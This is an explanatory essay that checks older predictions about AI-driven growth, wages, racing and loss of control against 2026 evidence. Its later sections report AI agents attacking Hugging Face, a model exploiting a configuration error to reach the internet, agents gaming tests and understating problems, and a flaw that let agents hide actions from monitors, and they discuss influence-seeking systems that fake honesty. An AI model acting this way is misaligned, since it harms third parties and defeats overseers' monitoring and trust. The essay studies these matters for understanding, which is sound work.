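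Publishing the methods might not be enough for smaller rivals to keep up. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that better algorithms for initial training have raised efficiency about 1.5-fold a year for small models and 2.5-fold for frontier ones. Over three years, that would multiply efficiency by about 3.4 for a small developer and 15.6 for a large one. The gap may exist only because researchers concentrated on methods for large models, where companies were spending their money. But if the best methods work only at large scale, a developer with little compute gains much less from learning them.

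Revenue can also keep growth within one developer, because a leader keeps its revenue even if other developers copy its algorithms. A better model brings in more revenue, which pays for chips and data that help produce the next model. Cunningham and colleagues consider it self-evident that this already happens inside individual companies.

Hanson expected collective growth. That has held for research that people direct, at least among the largest developers, but it is *not yet tested* for research that AI does largely by itself. No developer has reported such work at AL5, and the feedback loop is probably still below the threshold.

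Outsiders could easily miss the change when it comes. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* acknowledges that public tests can't show how much AI is speeding up work inside a laboratory. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concludes that nearly all evidence of this speed-up depends on patchy, voluntary disclosures by companies. Those disclosures can be inadequate even when their conclusions are right. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 case that its models posed very little risk from automated research, it accepted the conclusion for Claude Opus 4.6, but only because of later evidence, including METR's own tests.

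*Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* (Ghaffary) reports that Anthropic now plans to give outside evaluators access to internal systems and data comparable to its employees' access. These evaluators would be well placed to notice a widening gap between the company's internal models and the ones it sells, but they could disclose it only if Anthropic allowed them to.

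## Did wages, jobs and growth change as described?

Wages, jobs and growth have not changed as Hanson and Bostrom described. American payroll data show no widespread job losses from AI, and world output still grows by roughly 3 per cent a year. The clearest change is that American companies hire fewer young people for work that AI can do, though economists disagree about how much of the decline is due to AI. Hanson and Bostrom wrote about machines that can replace people in almost every job, so most of their predictions have not yet been tested.

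### From cheap copies to fast growth

Both men expected competition among cheap copies of programs to push human wages down to the cost of running a machine and leave nearly all income to the owners of capital. If a program can do a job as well as a person, its owners can run as many copies as their computers allow, and no employer will pay a person more than the cheapest copy costs. Bostrom thought wages might even fall below what a person needs to live on.

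Hanson expected that humans as a group would then be rich, but Bostrom thought most might be "idle rentiers" scraping by on savings or state support, according to *Superintelligence 18*, the reading group's next post on his book. The post itself calls this fairly unlikely, since people with even modest investments would do well as long as they kept their property and their numbers did not grow too fast.

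The last step in the argument concerns growth. Today's economy can build machines quickly but not the workers to use them, so each extra machine eventually adds less. That limit disappears if factories can make workers too. If a computer that runs one em earns back its full cost in two months, and its owner spends the money on another, the number of ems doubles every two months and output can grow with it. Hanson expected the em economy to double in weeks or months. If it doubled every month, it would be 4,096 times as large after a year.

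| Step | What it requires | Does it need emulations? |
|---|---|---|
| Extra workers cost almost nothing to copy | Software that can do the work | No |
| Copies replace people in nearly all jobs | Machines at least as good as people at those jobs | Hanson relied on them; Bostrom did not |
| Human pay falls to the cost of running a copy | Many competing owners and enough computers | No |
| The copies themselves live on bare-subsistence pay | Digital minds that earn and spend | Yes, or another kind of digital mind |
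| Capital takes nearly all the income | Human work that adds little, and secure property | No |
| Output doubles in weeks or months | Machines that can also build more machines | No, though Hanson's figure is for ems |

Only the first step has clearly happened. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the computing power that companies are building could support more AI agents than the United States has workers. The number of agents may therefore soon matter less than what each one can do. Prices can stay well above running costs while chips are scarce, as they were in early 2026.

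The prediction about pay would be wrong if machines could do nearly all work cheaply but people's pay stayed high. Hanson and Bostrom would also have expected high pay while machines still can't do most jobs.

### Short-lived copies and temporary agents

An agent instance, a single running copy of a model that works on a task and then stops, is the closest thing today to one of Hanson's spurs. Bostrom also expected emulations to have short lives, because they would be so cheap to copy that employers would often make one for a job and switch it off afterwards. Companies now use agents in this way.

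Spurs and agents differ in what they know when they start. A spur would begin with everything its original knew that morning, including years of experience in the job. A company can't yet copy its best accountant this way. It can make a thousand copies of an agent in a minute, but each one begins with its model's general training and whatever instructions and records the company provides.

An em would also have a life outside its work. Hanson's ems earn wages and can retire, and Bostrom thought that switching off a copied mind would in a sense kill a person. Today's agents have no income, because the customer pays the developer, so their use gives no evidence on whether competition would push ems' wages down to subsistence level. It doesn't test Bostrom's argument about population either, because companies decide how many agents to run and can shut them down when there is no work.

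### How a machine limits pay

The same reasoning can be applied to a single task. An employer who can use either a person or an AI system has no reason to pay the person more than the AI system's full cost, which is

*W* = (*T* + *C*)/*p*.

Here *T* is the token cost of one attempt, *C* is the cost of a person checking the result, and *p* is the chance that an attempt succeeds. The formula divides the cost by *p* because an agent that succeeds half the time, for example, needs two attempts on average. It assumes that the checker catches every failure and that a human worker's results need no checking.

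In a hypothetical example, an agent attempts a job that takes a person four hours. Each attempt uses five million input tokens at $3 per million and 100,000 output tokens at $15 per million, which costs $16.50. A reviewer who costs $60 an hour spends half an hour on each result, which adds $30. If half of the attempts succeed, each finished job costs $93, so the employer would pay a person at most $23.25 an hour to do it.

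| Change to the example | Cost of a finished job | Most a person could earn per hour |
|---|---|---|
| None | $93.00 | $23.25 |
| Tokens cost 90 per cent less | $63.30 | $15.83 |
| Tokens are free | $60.00 | $15.00 |
| Checking takes three minutes | $39.00 | $9.75 |
| Every attempt succeeds and nobody checks | $16.50 | $4.13 |
| The same, and tokens cost 90 per cent less | $1.65 | $0.41 |

In this example, faster checking lowers the limit more than free tokens do. As long as a person has to review the work, the cost of the AI system includes a human wage, so pay can't fall to the cost of computing. Bostrom's result holds only if machines can do the checking too.

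The limit also applies to only one task. Someone who can no longer earn a living from that task may move to work that AI does badly, as long as such work remains.

An analysis on Redwood Research's blog estimates how long a task AI agents can complete on a budget of between one thirty-second and a quarter of what a person would cost. It models success and affordability separately because, as tasks get longer, agents succeed less often but their successes are more likely to be within the budget.

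### Cheaper tokens and the price of finished work

Researchers agree that AI of a given quality has become cheaper, but their estimates of how fast vary widely. In *The Price of Progress* (2025), Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell by a factor of five to ten each year. They attributed part of the drop to better algorithms, which they estimated made models about three times as efficient each year.

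Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, measured the whole market instead, using more than 21,000 list prices and a scale of model quality built from benchmark scores. He estimated that the price per token at constant quality fell by about 40 per cent a year between January 2025 and July 2026, with a likely range of 10 to 59 per cent. This price fell in the months when new models appeared and did not fall from January to July 2026. For customers who kept using the same model, the price fell by only about 7 per cent a year.

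Zhu also cites a study by Emberson and Roodman, who found that the lowest cost of completing tasks has fallen thirteenfold each year since 2023. Epoch AI reported the same rate in September 2026.

| Estimate | What it follows | Cost of $10 worth of AI work a year later |
|---|---|---|
| Emberson and Roodman | The cheapest way to complete a task | $0.77 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | The price of a fixed benchmark score | $1 to $2 |
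| Zhu | List prices across the market, at constant quality | $6 |
| Zhu | The same models over time | $9.30 |

The estimates differ partly because they cover different periods and partly because the researchers measured different things. The limit on pay depends mostly on the price of the cheapest system that can do the job, so the faster estimates are more relevant to it. Zhu's figure is a better guide to prices across the market.

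His estimate also depends on which benchmarks he includes. He flagged six whose questions may have leaked into the models' training data. Without those six, the estimated fall shrinks to about 29 per cent a year, and the likely range includes no fall. Removing them hardly changes the ranking of the models, but it does change the measured distances between them, which his price index depends on.

The price of a completed task is harder to measure because models differ in how many tokens they use. Zhu could not establish that this price had fallen after adjusting for quality. But he applied a single set of token counts, from July or August 2026, to every earlier month. His data also covered only 14 of the 87 models that Emberson and Roodman found to be the cheapest for some level of performance. He accepts that this is too few to test their result, so the two studies don't contradict each other.

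However, finished work will probably get cheaper more slowly than tokens. Epoch AI points out that harder tasks often take more steps, and Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running frontier models was rising three- to eighteenfold a year. The limit on pay probably falls fastest for work that AI could already do a year or two ago, while work that only the newest models can do may still be expensive.

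### Fewer jobs for young workers

The most detailed evidence on jobs comes from the payroll company ADP. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, followed 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month at a fixed set of American firms from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by how much of the work language models could affect.

Total employment at these firms rose by about 6 per cent after November 2022, and by about 4 per cent in the most exposed group of occupations. But employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by 11 per cent in the two most exposed groups, while it rose by 10 per cent in the other three. The two most exposed groups therefore have 19 per cent fewer young workers than they would have if employment there had also grown by 10 per cent (89 rather than 110 for every 100 in 2022). There is no comparable gap among experienced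 workers.

Companies mostly made this change by hiring fewer young people, and dismissals did not rise. Employment fell most in occupations where people mainly ask Claude to do tasks for them, and was flat or rising where they mainly use it to help with their own work. This pattern is some of the best evidence that AI is involved, because a general slump in office work would not obviously produce it.

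Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim to have measured AI's effect. The occupations most exposed to AI also employ many graduates, and controlling for education halves the gap between the most and least exposed occupations, from 18 percentage points to nine. Exposed occupations had also boomed during the pandemic, and their decline began before ChatGPT appeared. But by late 2022 they were roughly back to where they had been before the boom, and they kept declining for more than three more years.

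Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers grew by about 13 percentage points in the ADP data but by about two in the American Community Survey, which is national. In the survey, the true change could have been zero. ADP's clients in the study are larger than typical firms and employ more people in exposed occupations.

The Harvard economist David Deming suspects that remote work caused the fall in junior hiring, which he said in OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) began about six months before ChatGPT's release. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York found that companies were less likely to hire recent graduates for jobs that people can do remotely, and that AI did not explain the rise in unemployment among young graduates. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, notes that other researchers have found that hiring of young,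 AI-exposed workers began to weaken in the United States and Britain in 2022. ChatGPT came out only at the end of November that year, which supports Deming's point about timing.

Remote work doesn't seem to explain the whole decline. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues allowed for it, the gap shrank only from 18 percentage points to 15, and exposed young workers also lost ground in jobs that people can't do from home. AI probably accounts for part of the decline, but the 19 per cent figure doesn't measure how much.

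### Pay has hardly moved

If AI were already pushing wages towards the cost of running a model, pay should be falling in the occupations it affects most. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found little difference in base pay between exposed and other occupations. Their data leave out bonuses and shares, which are important in many exposed jobs. Employers also often take years to adjust salaries, so a fall in pay could still follow the fall in hiring.

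In other American data, *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025) links greater exposure to AI to real hourly earnings about 2.6 per cent higher for graduates and 3.1 per cent higher for workers aged 30 to 49, but finds no clear change for those under 30. Unemployment among graduates in exposed occupations also rose by about half a percentage point. Some experienced workers may be earning more while others lose their jobs.

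Freelance writing looks more like Bostrom's scenario. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reports that on one online marketplace, writing jobs had fallen by 2 per cent and writers' monthly earnings by 5.2 per cent four months after ChatGPT's release. Freelancers are often paid by the piece, at prices that can change from job to job, so a cheap substitute can affect their income quickly. But another study in the report found that demand for freelance machine-learning programmers rose by 24 per cent. National studies in Denmark and the United States found no clear link between AI and total employment.

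### Do machines replace people or complement them?

The economist Tyler Cowen rejected the idea that machines would drive wages down. In a talk quoted in *Superintelligence 17*, he said smart machines would always complement people, though which people would change. He thought a doctor, for example, might become more of a therapist and motivational coach. He expected people who worked well with machines to grow very rich and employ many others as personal servants.

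Bostrom agreed that machines had long complemented human labour and raised wages, but he expected this to end once machines could do the whole job. Both views therefore fit the same evidence until machines get much better.

Software development is useful to examine because programmers adopted AI early. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers and compared each one who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer from the same week a year earlier. Developers who used every generation of tools, up to autonomous agents, saved 180 per cent more sets of code changes, but worked on only 50 per cent more projects and released only 30 per cent more software. App stores received more new apps, but people did not use new apps any more than before.

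Demirer and colleagues think human work holds back the later stages, such as reviewing code and preparing a release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and human effort. This elasticity measures how easily one input can replace the other, and a value below one means they mainly complement each other.

A simple formula shows why the difference matters so much:

*Y* = (½*A*^*ρ* + ½*H*^*ρ*)^(1/*ρ*), where *ρ* = (*σ* − 1)/*σ*.

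*Y* is finished output, *A* is work by AI, *H* is work by people and *σ* is the elasticity. Suppose *A* and *H* both start at one, then *A* rises by 180 per cent to 2.8 while *H* stays the same. If each input earns what it adds to output, the results are as follows.

| Elasticity | Rise in output | Rise in human pay | People's share of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 24 per cent | 137 per cent | 96 per cent |
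| 1 (the formula's limit) | 67 per cent | 67 per cent | 50 per cent |
| 4 | 84 per cent | 17 per cent | 32 per cent |

In every case, people started with half of the income. At the elasticity Demirer and colleagues estimate, human effort becomes the scarce input and people receive nearly all the income, the opposite of what Bostrom predicted. At an elasticity of 4, people's share falls but their pay still rises. AI has to be able to replace people almost completely before its running costs can lower their pay, so Cowen could be right about today's tools but wrong about later ones.

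The equal starting shares are an assumption, and the estimate of 0.25 comes from one industry and could rise if agents learn to review code and run releases reliably. Cowen's claim that machines will *always* be complements is still untested, for the same reason as Bostrom's claim.

### How far is growth from Christiano's marker?

Even an unlimited supply of AI work would raise output by only 26 per cent if the elasticity of substitution were 0.25 and the starting shares were equal. This helps explain why AI can greatly speed up one part of a job but barely affect economic growth.

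Christiano expected world output to double in four years before it first doubled in one. The table shows how far away that is:

| Yearly growth | Time to double |
|---|---|
| 3 per cent, roughly the world's current rate | 23 years |
| 4 per cent | 18 years |
| 7 per cent | 10 years |
| 19 per cent | 4 years |
| 100 per cent | 1 year |

Christiano predicted that world output would double over four years before it doubled in a single year. Neither has happened, so his prediction is *not yet tested*. It would fail only if the one-year doubling came first. To double in four years, output would have to grow by about 19 per cent a year, roughly six times the current rate. Even if growth jumped to that rate at the start of 2027, the doubling would take until the end of 2030.

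Most economists don't expect anything like this. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed economists, AI experts, skilled forecasters and the public between October 2025 and February 2026. The median respondent in each group expected the American economy to grow by 2.5 per cent a year by 2030, compared with standard forecasts of about 2 per cent.

The researchers also asked the economists to consider much faster AI progress, in which by 2030 AI could outperform every software engineer and run a company as well as a good chief executive, and robots could do nearly all household and factory tasks. This scenario comes close to Bostrom's cheap substitutes for human workers. The economists gave it a 14 per cent chance, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. Even in this scenario,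 their median forecast for growth was only 3.5 per cent. They expected the share of adults working or looking for work to fall from 62.6 per cent to 55 per cent by 2050, with AI responsible for about half of the fall.

The economists' main reasons were slow adoption, shortages of power and chips, and work that still depends on people. Some also pointed out that no developed economy has sustained double-digit growth. Hanson and Bostrom would answer that manufacturing workers has never been possible before. If the machines in the scenario can do nearly all work, the dependence on people is a much weaker reason, and 3.5 per cent looks low. But new factories and power stations take years to build, so growth could still be slow at first after such machines arrive. The economists were very unsure, giving an 80 per cent range of 1 to 7 per cent for growth in 2050.

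In that scenario, they also expected the richest tenth of Americans to own 80 per cent of the country's wealth by 2050. This is a fairly small step towards Bostrom's prediction that capital would earn all the income.

Official statistics may miss some of AI's growth. In *Import AI 459*, Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, describes a paper that puts the American AI sector at about $250 billion in 2025, less than 1 per cent of the economy. The paper estimates that the sector's output, adjusted for quality, is growing by 2,600 per cent a year. Spending grows far more slowly because the price of a given ability keeps falling. Clark finds it hard to reconcile what AI can do with economic data that look so normal.

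The 2,600 per cent figure depends heavily on how fast prices fall. American spending on AI computing rose 2.4-fold in 2025, from $90 billion to $219 billion. If prices fell by 40 per cent, as Zhu estimates, the quantity bought would have grown about fourfold, far less than the 27-fold rise that growth of 2,600 per cent implies.

Whether the world appears to pass Christiano's marker could depend on which prices are used. At 2025 prices, a 27-fold rise would turn a $250 billion sector into a $6.75 trillion one, adding more than a fifth to an American economy of about $30 trillion in a single year. Yet people might have little more food, housing or medical care. A fair test of Christiano's prediction should therefore use the ordinary measure of world output, which was the one available when he made the prediction.

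## Did competition erode caution and oversight?

Competition has weakened some of the promises AI companies made about caution. But in 2026 OpenAI still paused training twice and cancelled a planned release, after security incidents and failed tests. The best-known model of an AI race leaves out such incidents and test results.

### How the racing model works

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between *n* teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s* and otherwise works as intended.

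In the model, a team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and *µ*, with every value equally likely. When *µ* is high, capability mostly decides the race, so teams gain little by cutting safety.

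Armstrong and colleagues then look for the Nash equilibrium, in which no team could do better by changing only its own choice. The result depends on what the teams know:

| What each team knows | Winner's level of safety (at most 1) |
|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | *µ*/(*en*) |
| Only its own capability, *x* | *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1) |
| Everyone's capability | Δ/*e*, where Δ is the leader's margin over the second team |

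The last formula comes from comparing the second team's two options. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the second team can overtake it only by setting its own safety just below *s* − Δ, for an expected payoff of about *s* − Δ. If it stays behind, its expected payoff is (1 − *e*)*s*. Overtaking is therefore the better option whenever *s* is greater than Δ/*e*, so a leader that chooses a higher safety level than that will lose. With a margin of 0.3 and enmity of 1, the leader's safety is 0.3 and the risk of disaster is 70 per cent. Halving the enmity doubles the safety level to 0.6.

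The next table averages over all possible capabilities, with *µ* = 2:

| Teams and enmity | Risk if teams know nothing | If each knows its own capability | If all capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 0 per cent | 33 per cent | 42 per cent |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 60 per cent | 67 per cent | 67 per cent |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0 per cent | 19 per cent | 23 per cent |
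| Five teams, *e* = 0.5 | 20 per cent | 44 per cent | 45 per cent |

Armstrong and colleagues model an AI race in which more teams increase the danger and less enmity between teams usually reduces it. They were surprised that knowledge also increases the danger. A team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has a reason to take risks that a team without this knowledge lacks.

Adding teams can occasionally reduce the risk. If *µ* is 4, enmity is 0.5 and each team knows only its own capability, the risk falls from 4.7 per cent with two teams to 4.0 per cent with five. Only weak teams cut safety in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one.

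### Anthropic's pledge and OpenAI's pauses

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it requires as its models improve. The company had previously pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026) that Anthropic would no longer pause development if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

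The new pledge closely resembles the formula Δ/*e*, since Anthropic promises less caution when its lead is small. Leads at the frontier have mostly been narrow and short, so Anthropic would rarely have had to pause under this rule. Even so, it halted outside cyber evaluations and suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks, as it disclosed in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026).

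After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused the use of frontier models in its research clusters for runs that could execute code or reach the internet. It also paused part of its training for two weeks. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that new safeguards increase the compute needed for some parts of training by an average of 20 per cent. OpenAI said the safeguards were not a direct reaction to the attack, though the attack had shown how urgent they were.

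In September a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. According to the Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI then had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found several previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed before it resumed training on 1 October with internet access blocked. The Press Trust of India reported that the model gained access on 20 September, so the pause lasted at most 11 days.

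OpenAI also cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model failed safety and alignment tests, including tests of honesty, according to Stanciuc's *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* (2026). Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on 17 November. Customers waited at most 47 days longer for a better Astra, since GPT-6.1 was due no earlier than 1 October. The frontier rises by about two points on Epoch's index in that time, which is less than the uncertainty in a single model's score.

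### Calls to slow down

An employees' letter called "Pacing the Frontier" appeared in July. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier". He proposed that AI companies admit outside evaluators, coordinate the pace of progress, and support global cooperation. Anthropic committed only to admitting the evaluators. The news agency ANI reported that Altman agreed on the need to pace the frontier and promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too.

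Anthropic began to carry out its promise in October. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees now have company hardware, office space and much the same access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public. Earlier in the negotiations, Anthropic and OpenAI had sought much more control over what evaluators publish.

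In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), SE Gyges argued before the details were known that METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic socially, and has no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. METR has since disagreed with the company in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. METR did that work under an earlier arrangement, which also let Anthropic redact non-public information. Gyges's objection about authority still stands, because METR can publish a warning but can't make Anthropic act on it.

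OpenAI has also let outsiders look for weaknesses in its internal systems. A pilot review published by METR and Redwood Research on 22 October found several, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not checked the fixes.

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary one-page agreement. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes four layers of checks, including internal controls, a team that makes sure they work, and an outside auditor. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies set deadlines at a meeting with officials on 3 December. They agreed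 to form the internal teams and hire auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies also aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by then.

These measures add checks but don't limit how fast anyone develops AI. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) points out that Amodei published his essay while METR was measuring how much Anthropic's progress had sped up. Anthropic's call for a slower industry is consistent with the racing model, in which every team might prefer a safer race but none gains by slowing down alone.

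### Where the model fits and where it doesn't

The racing model explains Anthropic's policy change well. It is also consistent with *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), in which players who fell behind were more likely to choose unsafe development. The players responded to what their opponent had just done, which teams in the model's single race can't do. Restraint may therefore spread between companies too, as when Altman matched Amodei's offer to admit evaluators.

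The model explains OpenAI's pauses less well. OpenAI had close rivals, so its margin Δ was small and the formula implies very little safety. But the model treats a race as one choice followed by success or disaster, whereas real companies have accidents during the race and face the consequences. OpenAI, for example, has had to inform more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

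It is possible to add this cost to the model. Suppose a failure costs the developer responsible an extra amount *L*, perhaps in lost customers or legal penalties. If nobody knows anyone's capability, the same reasoning gives

*s* = [*L* + *µ*(1 + *L*)/*n*]/(*e* + *L*).

For five teams with *µ* = 2 and *e* = 1, the risk falls from 60 per cent when *L* is zero to 27 per cent when it is 0.5 and 10 per cent when it is 1. Public pressure can therefore offset a lot of competitive pressure. But this works only if a failure leaves somebody able to penalise the developer, so it would not deter a developer from risking a disaster that nobody survives.

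Competition also rewards caution when caution makes a product better. OpenAI said GPT-6.1 Astra was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what work it had done. A business customer would dislike both faults even if it had no interest in AI safety. The cancelled release is therefore only weak evidence that OpenAI would give up an advantage for safety alone.

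Newer theory also casts doubt on the model's warning about information. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises work by Fudenberg and Koh, in which two firms choose how fast to advance while facing a shared risk of disaster. The firms keep racing if the risk is low and stop if it is high, and a slower pace is harder to sustain when capabilities are hidden. Armstrong and colleagues found that ignorance makes a race safer, but the teams in their model never have to check whether a rival is keeping a promise.

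Anthropic faced a trade-off when it removed details from METR's report to avoid helping its rivals, because a rival that might agree to slow down would want to know how fast Anthropic is progressing.

Christiano's expectation that competition puts developers who hold back at a disadvantage has *held in part*. Anthropic weakened a promise because of competitors, and no large developer has stopped for long. But OpenAI accepted delays and higher costs and remained among the leaders, so developers seem able to pause briefly without falling behind.

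### Getting what you measure

*What failure looks like* describes a slower loss of control, in which competition favours whatever people can easily measure. Trial and error can show which messages persuade a voter, but not which ones help the voter decide well. Machine learning makes trial and error far more powerful because it can test a huge number of strategies. Christiano expected this to widen the gap between, for example, an investor's wealth on paper and their real control over resources.

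He thought people would cope for a while by choosing better measures. Once the systems became too complicated for that, people would need automated trial and error to design the repairs, and that process would again aim at something easy to measure. Meanwhile, people might be getting richer, so there might be no moment when everyone agreed that something had gone wrong.

Today's AI systems often pursue a measure of success instead of the goal itself. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* says they routinely take unintended actions to score well, such as writing code that only handles the known test cases or playing down problems in their work. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were also trying to get a passing score. Measures can mislead companies as well. Demirer and colleagues found that AI tools increased code changes far more than software releases, so a company that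 counted code changes would greatly overestimate its progress.

This fits the early stage of Christiano's account, in which people still notice the faults. Before GPT-6.1 Astra reached customers, OpenAI found in tests that the model reported poorly on its own work. The later stage, in which people can no longer tell good results from ones that only look good, is *not yet tested*.

*What failure looks like* describes the form Christiano thought failure would most likely take if people didn't solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe. He said in the comments that his median expectation was that they would, so a future without this kind of failure wouldn't show that he was wrong.

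### Systems that seek influence

Christiano also feared that training would produce AI systems that seek influence for its own sake. Influence helps with many different goals, whereas the developer intends a specific goal that training could easily miss. One reason for hope, he thought, was that developers change a model gradually, so it might learn roughly the right goal before it is capable enough to benefit from pretending to have it.

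Testing may not remove influence-seeking systems once they exist. If developers give more responsibility to systems that seem honest, an influence-seeking system can gain responsibility by seeming honest. Christiano compared efforts to suppress such systems to an immune system, which works only while it is more sophisticated than what it fights. Once AI outthinks people, other AI systems have to do the suppressing, and training puts them under the same pressure to seek influence.

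Christiano expected such systems to behave well until a crisis set off a cascade of failures. One reader objected that the most influential systems would have the most to lose from a catastrophe and so would police one another. Another replied that many Chinese military commanders became warlords at about the same time in the early twentieth century, without any strong agreement to do so. The first reader thought coordination would be difficult for systems about as powerful as companies but fairly easy for systems as powerful as countries.

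The attack on Hugging Face shows that AI agents can cooperate against their instructions, but it is weak evidence that they want lasting influence. METR thought the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored. Redwood Research calls motives like this "fitness-seeking", meaning that they centre on doing well in training and tests. It describes current misalignment as "still somewhat incoherent" and acknowledges that its analysis of how fitness-seeking might lead to a loss of human control is speculative.

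OpenAI's new safeguards include more use of AI models to monitor other models, an early version of Christiano's automated immune system. It could fail if some actions go unmonitored, which METR and Redwood warned about. Nobody has yet had to recover from a widespread failure of automated systems, so Christiano's most serious prediction is also *not yet tested*. Good behaviour before such a failure is only weak evidence against the prediction, because he expected influence-seeking systems to behave well until then.

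### Hanson's objection

Hanson thought Christiano was describing a problem that economists already understand. When an agent's work is hard for the person who hired it (the "principal") to observe, the agent can earn "agency rents", or income beyond what it would need to do the job. In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, Hanson argued that the principal's losses to these rents should grow roughly in line with the value of the work. If an agent produces 100 and the principal loses 10, the principal keeps 90. If the agent produces 1,000 instead, the principal is worse off only if it loses more than 910, so the share lost would have to rise from 10 per cent to more than 91 per cent.

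He found nothing in the economic literature to suggest that smarter agents cause such losses. Most models already assume perfectly rational agents, and the rents in those models are usually modest. He gave the example of a rich 12-year-old choosing someone to manage a fortune, and doubted that the child would be better off with a less capable manager. He thought anyone who considered AI a special case should explain why.

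Stuart Armstrong, who co-created the racing model, responded with examples of child rulers removed by their advisers, such as Edward V of England. In *And the AI would have got away with it too, if*, he argued that economists mostly study agents whom strong institutions can punish. His examples show that advisers can betray a ruler completely, but not that cleverer advisers are more likely to do so. One reader pointed out that showing this would require comparing how often child and adult rulers lose power.

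*What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?* (Carlier and Davidson, 2020) includes Christiano's answer that his account didn't need unusually high rents. He said ordinary rents would make AI systems richer, so people would share the world with a powerful competitor. If human wealth rose from 100 to 300 while AI systems acquired 700, people would be three times as rich but own only 30 per cent of the total. He thought people should care about their share of influence over the future, and that they would be worse off in absolute terms if they came into conflict with AI systems.

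Carlier and Davidson concluded that the principal-agent literature doesn't settle the matter, since it measures how much agents can extract but not what they do with it. Despite a long search, they found only two papers in which the principal was less rational than the agent. In comments reproduced in *What can the principal agent literature tell us about AI*, Hanson objected that people can accuse any theory of having unrealistic assumptions. He also said he had claimed only that the burden of proof lay with those who thought AI was different.

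The events of 2026 are not reassuring, but they support Hanson's view that agency theory is useful. His essay says that hidden actions and easy coordination among agents worsen agency problems, and the Hugging Face attack involved both. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) applies the same theory to language-model agents that secretly pursue their own goals. AI can therefore be an unusually difficult agent for reasons other than its intelligence, because copies of one model coordinate easily and work too fast for people to watch every step.

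Christiano's answer depends on AI systems keeping what they gain. Carlier and Davidson suggest that an AI system's rent could be extra computing power for its own purposes instead of money. By that standard, the agents in July took a small rent when they used OpenAI's computers for an attack nobody had assigned. They lost it when OpenAI shut them down, and no AI system has yet built up resources that its owner couldn't take back.
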